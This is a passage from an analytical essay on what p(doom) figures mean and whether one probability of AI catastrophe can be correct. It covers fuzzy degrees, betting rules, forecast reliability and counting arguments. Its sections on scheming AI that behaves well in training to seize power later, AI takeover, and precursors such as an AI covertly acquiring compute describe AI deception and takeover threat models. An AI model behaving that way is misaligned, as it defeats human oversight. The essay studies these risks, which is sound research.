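where d(x) is the degree to which future x counts as doom. Suppose someone gives a deadly takeover a degree of 1, mass death without a takeover 0.9, a survivable takeover 0.6, other lasting damage 0.2 and everything else 0. These degrees are only illustrations. With Christiano's probabilities, they give

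(0.11 × 1) + (0.09 × 0.9) + (0.11 × 0.6) + (0.15 × 0.2) = 0.287.

The 28.7% is an average degree of doom, not the probability of any event. Someone certain of a future that counted as doom to degree 0.287 would get the same figure as someone who gave extinction a 28.7% chance and expected paradise otherwise.

Sometimes the degree to which an outcome occurs has a natural unit, such as the share of people who die. When a reader asked what "most people die" meant, Christiano said that his 20% was the probability that more than half of humanity dies, and that it was fairly close to his estimate of the expected fraction of people killed. If the degree is the share of people who die, Zadeh's rule gives that expected fraction as the probability of "humanity dies". The two figures will be close if he thinks that AI would kill either almost nobody or almost everybody.

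Zadeh's rule and the weighted average use the same arithmetic. In the earlier example, a survivable takeover counts as doom under two definitions, "any takeover" and "any lasting damage", whose weights sum to 0.5. If we use 0.5 as its degree and calculate the others the same way, Zadeh's rule gives 24% again. We can also turn degrees into definitions by drawing a cutoff at random between 0 and 1 and counting every future whose degree reaches it as doom. The average probability of doom over all cutoffs is 28.7%.

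### What a bet on doom would pay

Two people betting on doom have to decide what happens to the money if the outcome counts as doom under some definitions but not others. Such outcomes have a combined probability of 35% on Christiano's list. The table gives the fair price of a $100 ticket under five rules. These prices don't account for the possibility that the winner may not live to collect, or for the fact that nobody could confirm that damage was irreversible.

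| Rule for the ticket | Fair price |
|---|---|
| It pays only if the future is doom under every definition | $11 |
| It pays if the future is doom under at least one definition | $46 |
| The seller refunds it if the definitions disagree | $17 |
| The parties draw a definition by lot, using the weights above | $24 |
| It pays $100 times the degree of doom | $28.70 |

A buyer who pays q dollars gains 100 − q with probability 0.11, loses q with probability 0.54 and otherwise gets her money back. The bet is fair when 0.11 × (100 − q) = 0.54 × q, so the refund price is about $17.

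People could make any of these bets without agreeing on what "doom" means, but they would have to agree on a rule for paying out. If that rule is precise enough to use, it can be written without the word "doom".

### Is half-believing something vague a matter of probability?

Suppose everyone knew exactly how the future would go, including that AI will take over and that most people will live comfortably under it. Someone might still only half agree that this outcome is doom, and no further fact would settle the question for her. Philosophers dispute whether half-believing this is the same kind of state as half-believing that a coin will land heads.

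Stephen Schiffer argues that partial beliefs about borderline cases don't follow the laws of probability, so we need to recognise two kinds of partial belief. If a man is borderline bald and, separately, borderline thin, someone may half-believe that he is bald and half-believe that he is thin. Her credence that two unrelated coin tosses both land heads would be a half times a half, or a quarter, but Schiffer argues that her belief that the man is both bald and thin can stay at about a half.

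Nicholas J. J. Smith defends a single kind of degree of belief. He holds that a person's degree of belief in a claim is the degree of truth she expects it to have, a view Keefe (2016) examines in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*. This is Zadeh's rule, with degrees of truth in place of degrees of membership. *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book by Williams (2011), explains the idea behind it, which is that a word is vague when applying it to one thing is about as true as applying it to anything very similar. If "doom" is vague, for example, one extra death shouldn't turn a disaster that is not doom into one that is.

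Smith accepts that these degrees of belief only sometimes behave like probabilities. In standard fuzzy logic, "A and B" is as true as the less true of A and B. If it is 0.6 true that a survivable takeover is doom, it is 0.4 true that it isn't, so it is 0.4 true that it both is and isn't. The weighted average gives that contradiction a probability of zero, because no definition makes a future both doom and not doom. The two methods can therefore give the same value for "doom" but different values for longer statements that contain it. Keefe discusses a worry about Smith's account, which is that vagueness and uncertainty produce degrees with different structures.

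Hartry Field proposed a third answer in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. He treats vagueness as a kind of indeterminacy. For example, it may be indeterminate whether "rich" applies to certain moderately rich people. On his account, a person's credence in a claim should equal her credence that the claim is determinately true. With Christiano's numbers, that gives 11% for doom and 54% for no doom. These add up to only 65% because neither claim is determinately true in the other futures.

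Whether Field's credences are foolish depends on the rule for paying out bets. Someone with these credences would think it fair to sell a $100 ticket on doom for $11 and another on no doom for $54. If a judge then had to declare one ticket the winner, the seller would take in $65 and pay out $100 whatever happened. If the judge could rule that neither ticket wins in a disputed future, both prices would be fair.

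Williams has suggested that when a matter is indeterminate, we can't work out what to believe by aiming to believe what is true. That might explain why people react so differently to borderline cases, and why the philosophers haven't agreed.

People who have to act on Christiano's list don't need to resolve the dispute. They can estimate the loss in each of the five futures and calculate the expected value as before. They shouldn't substitute the degree of doom for the loss, because the degree measures how well the word fits a future, not how bad that future would be. For example, everyone dying instantly might be a clearer case of doom than an endless dystopia without being worse.

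### A third of the future that fits no category

The five futures cover every possibility only because the last row includes everything the others leave out. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Christiano with a rough list that handled the remaining possibilities differently. He gave a 60% chance that people solve alignment before losing the world to AI, assuming that one or the other happens. He added a 10% chance that people misuse AI with existentially bad results, for example by using it to make weapons.

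He then reserved 33% for futures that don't fit his categories very well, which he labeled with three question marks. He called this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. His other results were 24% for takeover, 31% for doom of any kind and 36% for "fine".

We can reproduce his figures. If we leave out the 33%, misuse has a probability of 10%, takeover 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, and a good outcome 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. Multiplying these by the remaining 0.67 gives about 7%, 24% and 36%, so misuse and takeover together total about 31%.

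Reserving a remainder for unforeseen futures keeps a forecaster from dividing the whole 100% among the scenarios she has thought of. It also gives a lower and an upper bound to use in decisions. Ngo's total for doom is 31% if every unforeseen future turns out well and 64% if every one turns out badly. A precaution worth taking at any probability above 5% is worth taking either way, and one worth taking only above 80% isn't.

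A threshold of 50% is harder, because the answer depends on how the unforeseen futures divide between good and bad, which the 33% remainder doesn't specify. Quoting the 31% alone as Ngo's p(doom) assumes that all the unforeseen futures will be fine. If they divide in the same proportion as the foreseen ones, the figure is 31/67, or 46%, which happens to equal Christiano's. The remainder is also hard to test, since after almost any surprise a forecaster could say she had set the 33% aside for that sort of thing.

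Some readers of Ngo's post *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* questioned the label "Knightian". One pointed out that Ngo was putting a number on this uncertainty like any other, and preferred to call it "model error". Another objected that "Knightian" implies the uncertainty is partly irreducible. "Model error" seems the better name for uncertainty expressed as a percentage. Ngo advises people who state a credence to mention that it would differ under another view of such uncertainty. For instance, a speaker might give 90% as her "inside view", based only on her own picture of how AI will develop.

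Ngo noticed that many of his figures were close to Christiano's and took this mostly as a sign of how uninformative explicit credences are on this subject. Christiano agreed that his numbers added little beyond quantifying a basic stance.

### If people do nothing, and all things considered

Christiano's 22% for takeover takes into account the efforts he expected people to make to prevent it. It combines 15% for a takeover by AI that people build and 7% for a later takeover by AI that AI systems build. In the discussion of his list, he said that the first of these would be about 50% if people made no effort. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought it would more likely be 80–90%. He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent possibility, partly because it is hard to separate voluntary measures from government regulation.

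The 50% and the 15% together reveal something that neither does alone. Let e be the probability that people make a real effort, and r the risk that remains if they do. Then

0.15 = 0.5 × (1 − e) + r × e.

Since r can't be negative, 0.5 × (1 − e) can't be more than 0.15, so e must be at least 0.7. If we treat effort as all or nothing, Christiano was at least 70% confident that people would make the effort, which is a judgement more about companies and governments than about machines.

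Two people can also reach the same number while disagreeing about whether human action changes the risk. One thinks AI carries a 10% risk whatever anyone does. The other thinks the risk is 90% if development continues at full speed and 1% if people slow down, and she is 90% sure they will slow down. Her total is (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.01), or about 10%. Her p(doom) is low because she expects people to treat AI as extremely dangerous, but listeners may take the low number as a reason not to slow down.

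The condition in a conditional probability has to be specific as well. One reader told Christiano that he put the probability of disaster above 95% if efforts to govern AI were mostly ineffective. Christiano first thought he meant that nobody tried, but the reader explained that he meant efforts that prove insufficient for whatever the risk turns out to be. Insufficient precautions are already part of that condition, so a very high probability of disaster is unsurprising.

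In the 2026 lectures, Christiano said a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real probability was much lower because they won't do that, but he still called it exceptionally high with realistic policies. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures, gave the 50% with its condition, but by the end of the same sentence he was talking about driving "this risk down from 50%", as though 50% were the current estimate.

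Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes two more estimates, both for the following year alone. Christiano put the risk of losing control at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that would slow them down.

### Forecasting what people can still change

*Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) urges people worried about AI to give up the term. One commenter added that p(doom) sounds like a constant of nature and encourages fatalism because it leaves out what people do in response to the risk.

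Another critic gives the example of a man who tells his wife there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She may take this as a sign that he isn't committed and raise her own estimate to 14%, which alarms him. Similarly, a head of state who says she doesn't expect rival countries to slow down AI development is also telling them that she doesn't intend to slow down. The critic thinks people in such a position should discuss what they want to do and leave forecasts to spectators.

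Defenders of p(doom) reply that people sensibly forecast other outcomes that depend on human choices, such as whether their country will win a war or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals. They add that most people have little influence over the outcome anyway. One forum user guessed that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst possible choices.

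That is a good reason to think he can put a probability on doom without first deciding how to spend his own life, but a poor one for doing nothing. By the calculation Gowers used, cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points is equivalent to saving about 800,000 lives, so even a hundredth of that reduction would be worth a career. The guess also applies only to one person acting alone, and millions of voters who reasoned this way could together change a great deal.

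The reply fails for people with real power. A president deciding whether to restrict AI development needs one probability of disaster if she does and another if she doesn't. A single overall probability averages the two, weighted by how likely the speaker thinks she is to restrict it, and she is in a better position to judge that than the speaker.

### Whether to stop using the term

King's main complaint was that p(doom) is ambiguous. People use it for the chance that AI kills everyone within 5–10 years, within 80–200 years or, in the case of the podcaster Lex Fridman, ever. Some also include nuclear war and climate change. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* noted that someone could give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100 if they expect existing methods to stall but think human-level AI will be hard to align when it comes. King also thought the term had become a sign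 of group membership, and that outsiders dismiss it as a made-up number. He recommended describing the exact event to people who understand probability and using ordinary words such as "risky" with everyone else.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A listener who discussed his figures gave 10% for extinction by 2050 but 60% for doom. They nearly agree on extinction by 2050, but their figures for doom, which has no definition or date, differ by a factor of five. Some of that gap may be a real disagreement about what happens after 2050 or about outcomes short of extinction, but the p(doom) figures alone aren't enough to tell how much.

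*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the number as a quick way to sort people, much as the podcast host did. Its author would explain the basic arguments to an AI company employee who answered "less than 1%". If the employee answered 80%, he would instead discuss what people in that job should do. He concedes that people mean different things by the term and doesn't want to spread it further, but he thinks the question is a good way to start a conversation about reasons.

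The ambiguity usually does little harm when we sort people this coarsely. Christiano's highest figure is about four times his lowest, so we could easily confuse 15% with 40%, but not 1% with 80%. But one critic has met people who put their p(doom) at about zero because they think that AI might well kill 99.999% of humanity and keep thousands of people alive for science. Using the quick test, we would classify them as unworried.

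Another defence of giving a number is that "I'm worried about AI risk" is even vaguer than "50%". That is true, but listeners can tell that "worried" is vague and may ask what the speaker means. They are less likely to ask about "50%", because it sounds as if someone has already worked out the details.

Some critics would change the topic as well as the wording. *Don't focus on updating P doom* recommends discussing concrete models of how AI might go wrong, and how news changes those models. It compares AI safety to a board game, in which a good player concentrates on where to place the next stone and estimates her odds of winning afterwards, if at all.

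A person's p(doom) can leave out how much the evidence has changed their mind. A hypothetical pessimist starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity is doomed, then studies a promising alignment method and lowers his odds to 9 to 1. His p(doom) is still a gloomy 90%, but his odds have fallen by a factor of 11, so he has found strong evidence that things may go well. Someone who started at even odds and trusted his reading of the method would move to 11 to 1 in favour of survival, a p(doom) of about 8%.

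## Arguments over whether one probability can be right

The pessimist at 90% and the person at 8% differ only in their starting odds. If we knew the correct starting odds, we could tell who was right. One old proposal, the principle of indifference, is to give all possibilities the same weight when there is no reason to favour any of them over the others.

### Equal weights depend on how people divide the possibilities

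Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about it. How likely is the next cube to have sides of 1 cm or less? If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But we could also describe the cubes by the area of a face, which can be up to 4 cm². A cube with 1 cm sides has faces of 1 cm², so if all areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If all volumes up to 8 cm³ are equally likely, it is 1/8.

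This puzzle, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is related to an older one by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies to AI. Bertrand's puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on it, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

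Each answer is correct for one way of drawing chords. The question has no answer until someone says how the chord is drawn. We could settle the cube question similarly, by finding out whether the factory's machine sets the length or the volume.

### Counting the goals an AI could have

Arguments that AI will probably be dangerous often start by counting possible AI systems. The best-known example concerns "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training so that they can gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, reasons that a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now helps it pursue that goal later. On this reasoning, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

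Carlsmith prefers what he calls the "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues only that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024) answer with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Suppose researchers train a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers and show it 992 of the 100 million possible problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992, and almost all of them get most of the other problems wrong. If we judged by counting these functions, we would expect the network to memorise its examples and fail at everything else. In practice, networks trained this way learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

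Belrose and Pope conclude that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference. They consider a repair by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would give equal weights only to the possible values of whatever explains the rest, as the machine's setting explains the cube's size. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, this would favour counting goals. Belrose and Pope think behaviour explains goals, because an AI learns many habits of behaviour and people describe some of them as a goal.

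### Can better weights save the argument?

Defenders of counting reply that the parody should count settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the network's behaviour depends on them. Many more settings produce a given simple function than a given complicated one. Counting settings therefore gives much more weight to simple rules such as addition, and the count no longer predicts that networks will only memorise.

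Parameters also already have a probability measure, because developers draw their starting values at random from a known distribution. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that a random draw from this distribution has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. They also found that networks that generalised badly occupied smaller regions of parameter space than networks that generalised well.

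This is the nearest thing to a correct weighting in this dispute, but we can't use it to work out how common friendly goals are, because nobody knows which settings would produce a friendly superintelligence. Developers also train networks instead of drawing them at random until one works, and Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't pick settings exactly in proportion to this measure and how well they fit the data. And if random settings would produce even a small language model only 1 time in 10^360,000,000, being very rare among random networks is no sign that something is hard to train.

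A commenter called williawa, replying to *Counting arguments in AI safety*, argued that the choice of weights hardly matters, because friendly minds will be a tiny share of almost any space of minds unless we build human values into the weights. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, since "almost any space" also needs a weighting. He added that a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution produced legs again and again because they were useful.

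By the end of the exchange, the two were closer than they first seemed. Williawa illustrated his view with made-up numbers. He gave a random superintelligent network a one in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, rising to perhaps 20% if developers start from a network trained to predict text, and perhaps 50% after further training. On these numbers, nearly all of the final probability comes from beliefs about training. The author accepted that counting should provide some evidence, but thought it provides less the further the count is from how developers actually build AI.

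Carlsmith had made a similar point about his own argument. A hundred training steps that each rule out half the remaining goals would reduce 10^30 goals to about one. But training can only separate goals that lead to different behaviour, and a good schemer behaves just like an honest model. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed to a 2023 experiment in which an AI learned to run to the right in a video game instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training rounds fixed this. Another commenter replied that the game-playing AI was far too simple to scheme, so the experiment couldn't show what happens with an AI that can.

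Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments doesn't justify that number, because without weights over goals we can't say whether schemers are rare or common. The low figure has to rest on their other evidence, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions that change little when their inputs change. That is a claim about training that other researchers can test.

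### What an agent with random goals would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks how much we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals. He spreads probability evenly over possible desires and works out which choices a rational agent would make. Between any two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more than two, it leans towards options that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged or give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that the results give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. When readers objected, he agreed that his way of spreading probability was the assumption to challenge, and asked them which distribution he should have used instead.

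Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to avoid that question by proving results for every symmetric distribution, meaning any that treats all outcomes alike. If one option lets an agent do everything a second option does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take the first. But Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely have this form, because taking one path usually closes off others.

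When neither option includes the other, the probability again depends on how the outcomes are listed. Suppose one door leads to a choice between A and B, and the other leads only to C. If the distribution is symmetric, each outcome is the agent's favourite a third of the time, so it takes the first door with probability 2/3. If C turns out to come in two versions that the agent could choose between, and all four outcomes are treated alike, the probability drops to 1/2. Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power is closer to an option that includes all the others.

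### No comparison, no model and no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasts of extinction from AI, however people arrive at them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only with past cases, a model, or personal judgement backed by a track record. They reject past cases because nothing that has happened is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligence.

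A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid impact has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to sizes they have never seen. For AI, some estimates of the computing power a human-level system would need assume that it is about as much as a human brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions far weaker than the ones about asteroids, and they add that the estimates don't show whether people would lose control of such a system.

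This leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants were paid to argue for months, but few changed their minds. Averaging the answers may not help, because forecasters can share a bias. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers from 241 language models clustered around 10% on a question to which AI researchers had given answers from 0% to 100%. The models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

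Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can't tell from a track record who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never states a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score.

The number is so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and tens of thousands of forecasts would be enough. Checking the low forecasts directly takes even fewer. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of that would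 be only 0.99^300, or about 5%. So people can detect gross exaggeration of small risks if they have enough small risks to check.

However, a forecaster who passes this test on earthquakes and coups still has no record of forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. This part of their argument doesn't depend on the figure of a trillion.

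They suspect that forecasts are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study it. They also point to the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who states 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. This incentive applies to ordinary rare events but not to extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty.

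### A defence of numbers for one-off events

Scott Alexander defends such numbers in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that everyone accepts that an expert may call a landing on Mars by 2050 "very unlikely", and that "5%" makes the same kind of claim more clearly. He also denies that a probability has to show how much its author knows. Someone can give 50% for heads both on a fair coin and on a coin she suspects is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence she has can ask her.

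Alexander's example of a useful number comes from Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using 17% than by using a random number. If critics object that 17% isn't really the probability of impeachment, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" instead, as long as people treat it exactly as they would a probability.

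This works well for impeachments, where events to which Samotsvety give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Alexander concedes that people should treat their numbers for AI as more tentative. But the trader preferred Samotsvety's number because of their record on similar questions, and no such record exists for AI extinction. Alexander's argument shows that a person may sensibly state a credence in extinction, but not that anyone else should adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to governments' use of these forecasts, so they could accept the first point.

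Alexander also says that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should give a probability of 50%. This applies the principle of indifference again, to a list of two possibilities. With three (AI destroys the world, AI takes it over but leaves it standing, or neither), the probability that AI destroys the world would be 33%. His coin examples avoid this problem because he labels one side "heads" without revealing which, so the two names are interchangeable, unlike "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't". The slip barely weakens his defence, because he goes on to say that nobody is this ignorant. For instance, we know that most technologies don't destroy the world.

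A bet can also get a number from someone who refuses to give one. In a discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, Williawa asked its author to imagine watching a world he doesn't live in. He would win a billion dollars if superintelligence spares everyone there and pay one cent if it doesn't. Refusing seems absurd, but accepting shows only that his credence in doom is below about 99.999999999%. The author replied that he would accept lopsided bets and turn down those near even odds, which suggests a range of credences instead of a single one.

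### Rival models that fit the same past

Narayanan and Kapoor object that human forecasters have too little to base an estimate on. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) goes further, arguing that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't find the one right number. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value on the available evidence. The risk from an asteroid is canonical, since astronomers who start with different guesses soon agree once they have tracked it. The author thinks the risk from AI is not canonical.

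The first argument uses Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one model is true, divided by its probability if the rival model is true. Suppose a high-risk model of AI gives a 90% chance of doom and a low-risk model gives 2%. A sceptic starts at odds of 1:9 in favour of the high-risk model, and a pessimist starts at 9:1. The table shows each person's credence in the high-risk model after evidence of different strengths.

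| Likelihood ratio | Sceptic (started at 1:9) | Pessimist (started at 9:1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 10.9% | 90.8% |
| 10 | 53% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 99.99% |

Evidence with a ratio of 1.1 barely moves either of them. Their credences in doom itself come to about 12% and 82%. Only strong evidence would bring them together, and the author argues that we have none, because both models predict the same history up to now: AI improves, companies release it, and the world doesn't end. If the ratio stays near 1, their final credences depend almost entirely on their starting odds.

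A common proposal for how a perfect reasoner could work out the right starting odds is to favour simpler models, halving a model's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. But the length of a description depends on the language used, as it did for errors in an AI's aims. If the high-risk model is ten bits shorter than the alternative in one language and ten bits longer in another, its starting odds are 1,024 to 1 in the first and 1 to 1,024 in the second. The length of the rules for translating between the languages limits how large this difference can be. The author accepts this limit, and so doesn't claim that every p(doom) is as good as any other.

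New evidence can push the two sides further apart. The author imagines a new AI model that finds many unknown security flaws. A pessimist may see a dangerous ability, while a sceptic may see a tool for fixing software. If most new evidence can be read both ways like this, the gap between them may never close.

One commenter objected that strong evidence is common. Aliens on a planet that no meteor had ever hit could still use physics to predict the result if they saw one the size of the Moon approaching. Similarly, people who argue about AI appeal to checkable facts about algorithms, economics and politics. The author replied that the aliens agree on how impacts work, whereas people arguing about AI disagree about the mechanism. More data helps only if the rival models predict different data.

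That is correct, but the essay assumes that they don't. Two models can both be compatible with the past without predicting it equally well. Suppose a vague model gives even odds to each of ten experimental results, and a rival gives 90% to the result that occurs each time. Each result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in the rival's favour, and the ten ratios multiply to about 357. Someone who started with 90% on the vague model would end with about 2.5% on it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, criticises them for offering no theory that data could falsify. If that is right, their theory should lose probability whenever a more exact rival predicts well.

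Years without doom are also evidence against a model that predicts it, unless the model puts the danger later. A model with a 10% risk of doom each year gives ten years without it a probability of 0.9^10, or 35%. After ten such years, the model's odds relative to a model with no risk fall by almost two-thirds.

The author answers that models are made of parts, so a pessimist can adopt whichever account best predicts today's AI and add his own prediction of how things end. The ratio between the two combined models is then 1. But the pessimist has to assume that AI will stop following the pattern once it is powerful enough. Researchers can study part of that assumption, such as by testing whether systems behave differently as they become more capable or when there are signs that nobody is watching. They can't observe the last step, from systems that couldn't take over to systems that could.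 How much disagreement remains therefore depends on how much people think can change in that step, and the essay doesn't prove that nearly all of it remains.

### Losing something for ever

The second argument concerns the definition of the event. If existential catastrophe means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, nobody could ever confirm that it had happened, because humanity might still recover later. Christiano's permanent loss of control has the same problem.

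The author turns this into a proof about computer programs that sort futures into "doom" and "not doom". A program has to stop reading after a finite stretch of history to give an answer. Suppose it stops after a million years and outputs "doom". Another future could match the first for those million years and then recover, and the program would wrongly label it "doom" too. Every such program therefore misclassifies some futures, and the author shows that reducing the errors requires information that no general method can compute. The author concludes that any precise percentage for this kind of risk is an illusion.

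The proof about programs is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an event that nobody can verify can still have a probability. Suppose that after a collapse humanity has a 20% chance of recovering in the first century, 10% in the second if it hasn't yet recovered, 5% in the third, and so on, halving each time. The probability that it never recovers is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65.

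After five centuries without a recovery, the probability that the loss is permanent rises to nearly 99%. It never reaches 100%, so no one can ever confirm that the loss is permanent, but it has a definite value at every date. A program that stopped after five centuries and called every unrecovered future "doom" would be wrong in fewer than 1% of all futures. We don't know the real chances of recovery, but that is the same problem as in the first argument.

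The second argument does give people a reason to forecast outcomes that a finite stretch of history decides, where they can. One example is "No humans are alive on 1 January 2037", which is about a single date.

### Agreeing in advance what the evidence will mean

The essay's remedy is for rivals to look for precursors, observable events that both sides think would have to happen before a catastrophe. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Both sides also have to agree, before such an event happens, how it would change the odds.

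Suppose the sceptic and the pessimist agree that this event has a 30% chance by 2030 under the high-risk model and a 3% chance under the low-risk model. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 10, and their credences in the high-risk model rise to 53% and 98.9% respectively. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.70/0.97, or 0.72, and their credences fall only to about 7% and 87%. But if ten independent precursors with the same chances all failed to occur, the pessimist's credence would fall from 90% to about 26%, which is why some forecasters build trees of such questions.

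The Cosmos Institute essay similarly distinguishes proximate estimates, such as how often current alignment techniques fail, from the ultimate estimate of doom. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the proximate estimates included the share of patients who needed hospital care, and the ultimate estimate was the share of infected people who died. Doctors could connect the two because they saw what happened to patients in hospital. Nobody has seen how a failure rate in a laboratory connects to extinction, so people would have to agree on that connection as well as on the proximate estimates.

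People will find it hardest to agree about scheming. A pessimist who expects AI to hide its aims until it can win also expects few warning signs, and may give the $100 million theft a 4% chance instead of 30%. If no theft happens, the ratio is then 0.96/0.97, or about 0.99, so another year without one would give him almost no reason to change his mind.

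## Ranges, belief and plausibility, and resilience as ways to state a credence

The sceptic puts 10% on the high-risk model, the pessimist puts 90% on it, and they have little evidence that could bring them to agree. Someone who finds both views reasonable could pick a number in between, but that would hide how little she knows. She could instead give a range, report the evidence for and against separately, or give one number and say how easily it would change.

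*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, by Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the problem with a die. You have seen three of its six faces. One has a star and two are blank. The three you haven't seen could have anything on them. How likely is a roll to show a star?

### The lower and upper values

Suppose the die is fair, so each face has a 1/6 chance of coming up. The roll can end in four ways: the star you have seen, a blank you have seen, an unseen face with a star, or an unseen face without one. The first has a weight of 1/6 and the second 2/6. The last two have a combined weight of 3/6, but you don't know how to divide it between them.

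"The roll shows a star" is made up of the first and third outcomes, so your probability measure doesn't define a weight for it. You can still put bounds on it. The inner measure of an event is the weight of the largest set you can weigh inside the event. Here that set is the star you have seen, so the inner measure is 1/6. The outer measure is the weight of the smallest set you can weigh that contains the event. Here that set is the seen star plus all three unseen faces, so the outer measure is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6.

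Lohn calls the lower value Belief and the upper value Plausibility. Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s from earlier work by Arthur Dempster. *Toward a Dempster-Shafer theory of concepts* (2019) notes that inner measures are always belief functions in this theory, and outer measures are always plausibility functions. Belief in a claim is the total weight of the evidence that guarantees it. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the Belief in its opposite:

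Plausibility(star) = 1 − Belief(no star) = 1 − 2/6 = 4/6.

Belief in this technical sense is not a credence, because your Belief in a star and your Belief in no star add up to 1/2 rather than 1. The unseen faces support neither.

Lohn writes this as a triplet [C, N, I] that adds up to 1, where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. For the die, with a star as the "catastrophe", the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

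The theory is most natural when the evidence is about a source and not about the event itself. Suppose a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. If she is reliable, he did it, but if she isn't, her testimony is no evidence either way. The triplet for his guilt is [0.8, 0, 0.2], whereas a probability of 80% would imply a 20% chance that he is innocent.

### Can people 250 times apart share a Belief?

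Lohn cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and concerned people put it at 0.25. He points out that both groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, for example if the sceptics held the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the case for a catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know.

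Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility and doubts that it describes the real groups. The precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones influenced the concerned people, and the slowness of most big changes influenced the sceptics, so the two groups' Beliefs probably differ too.

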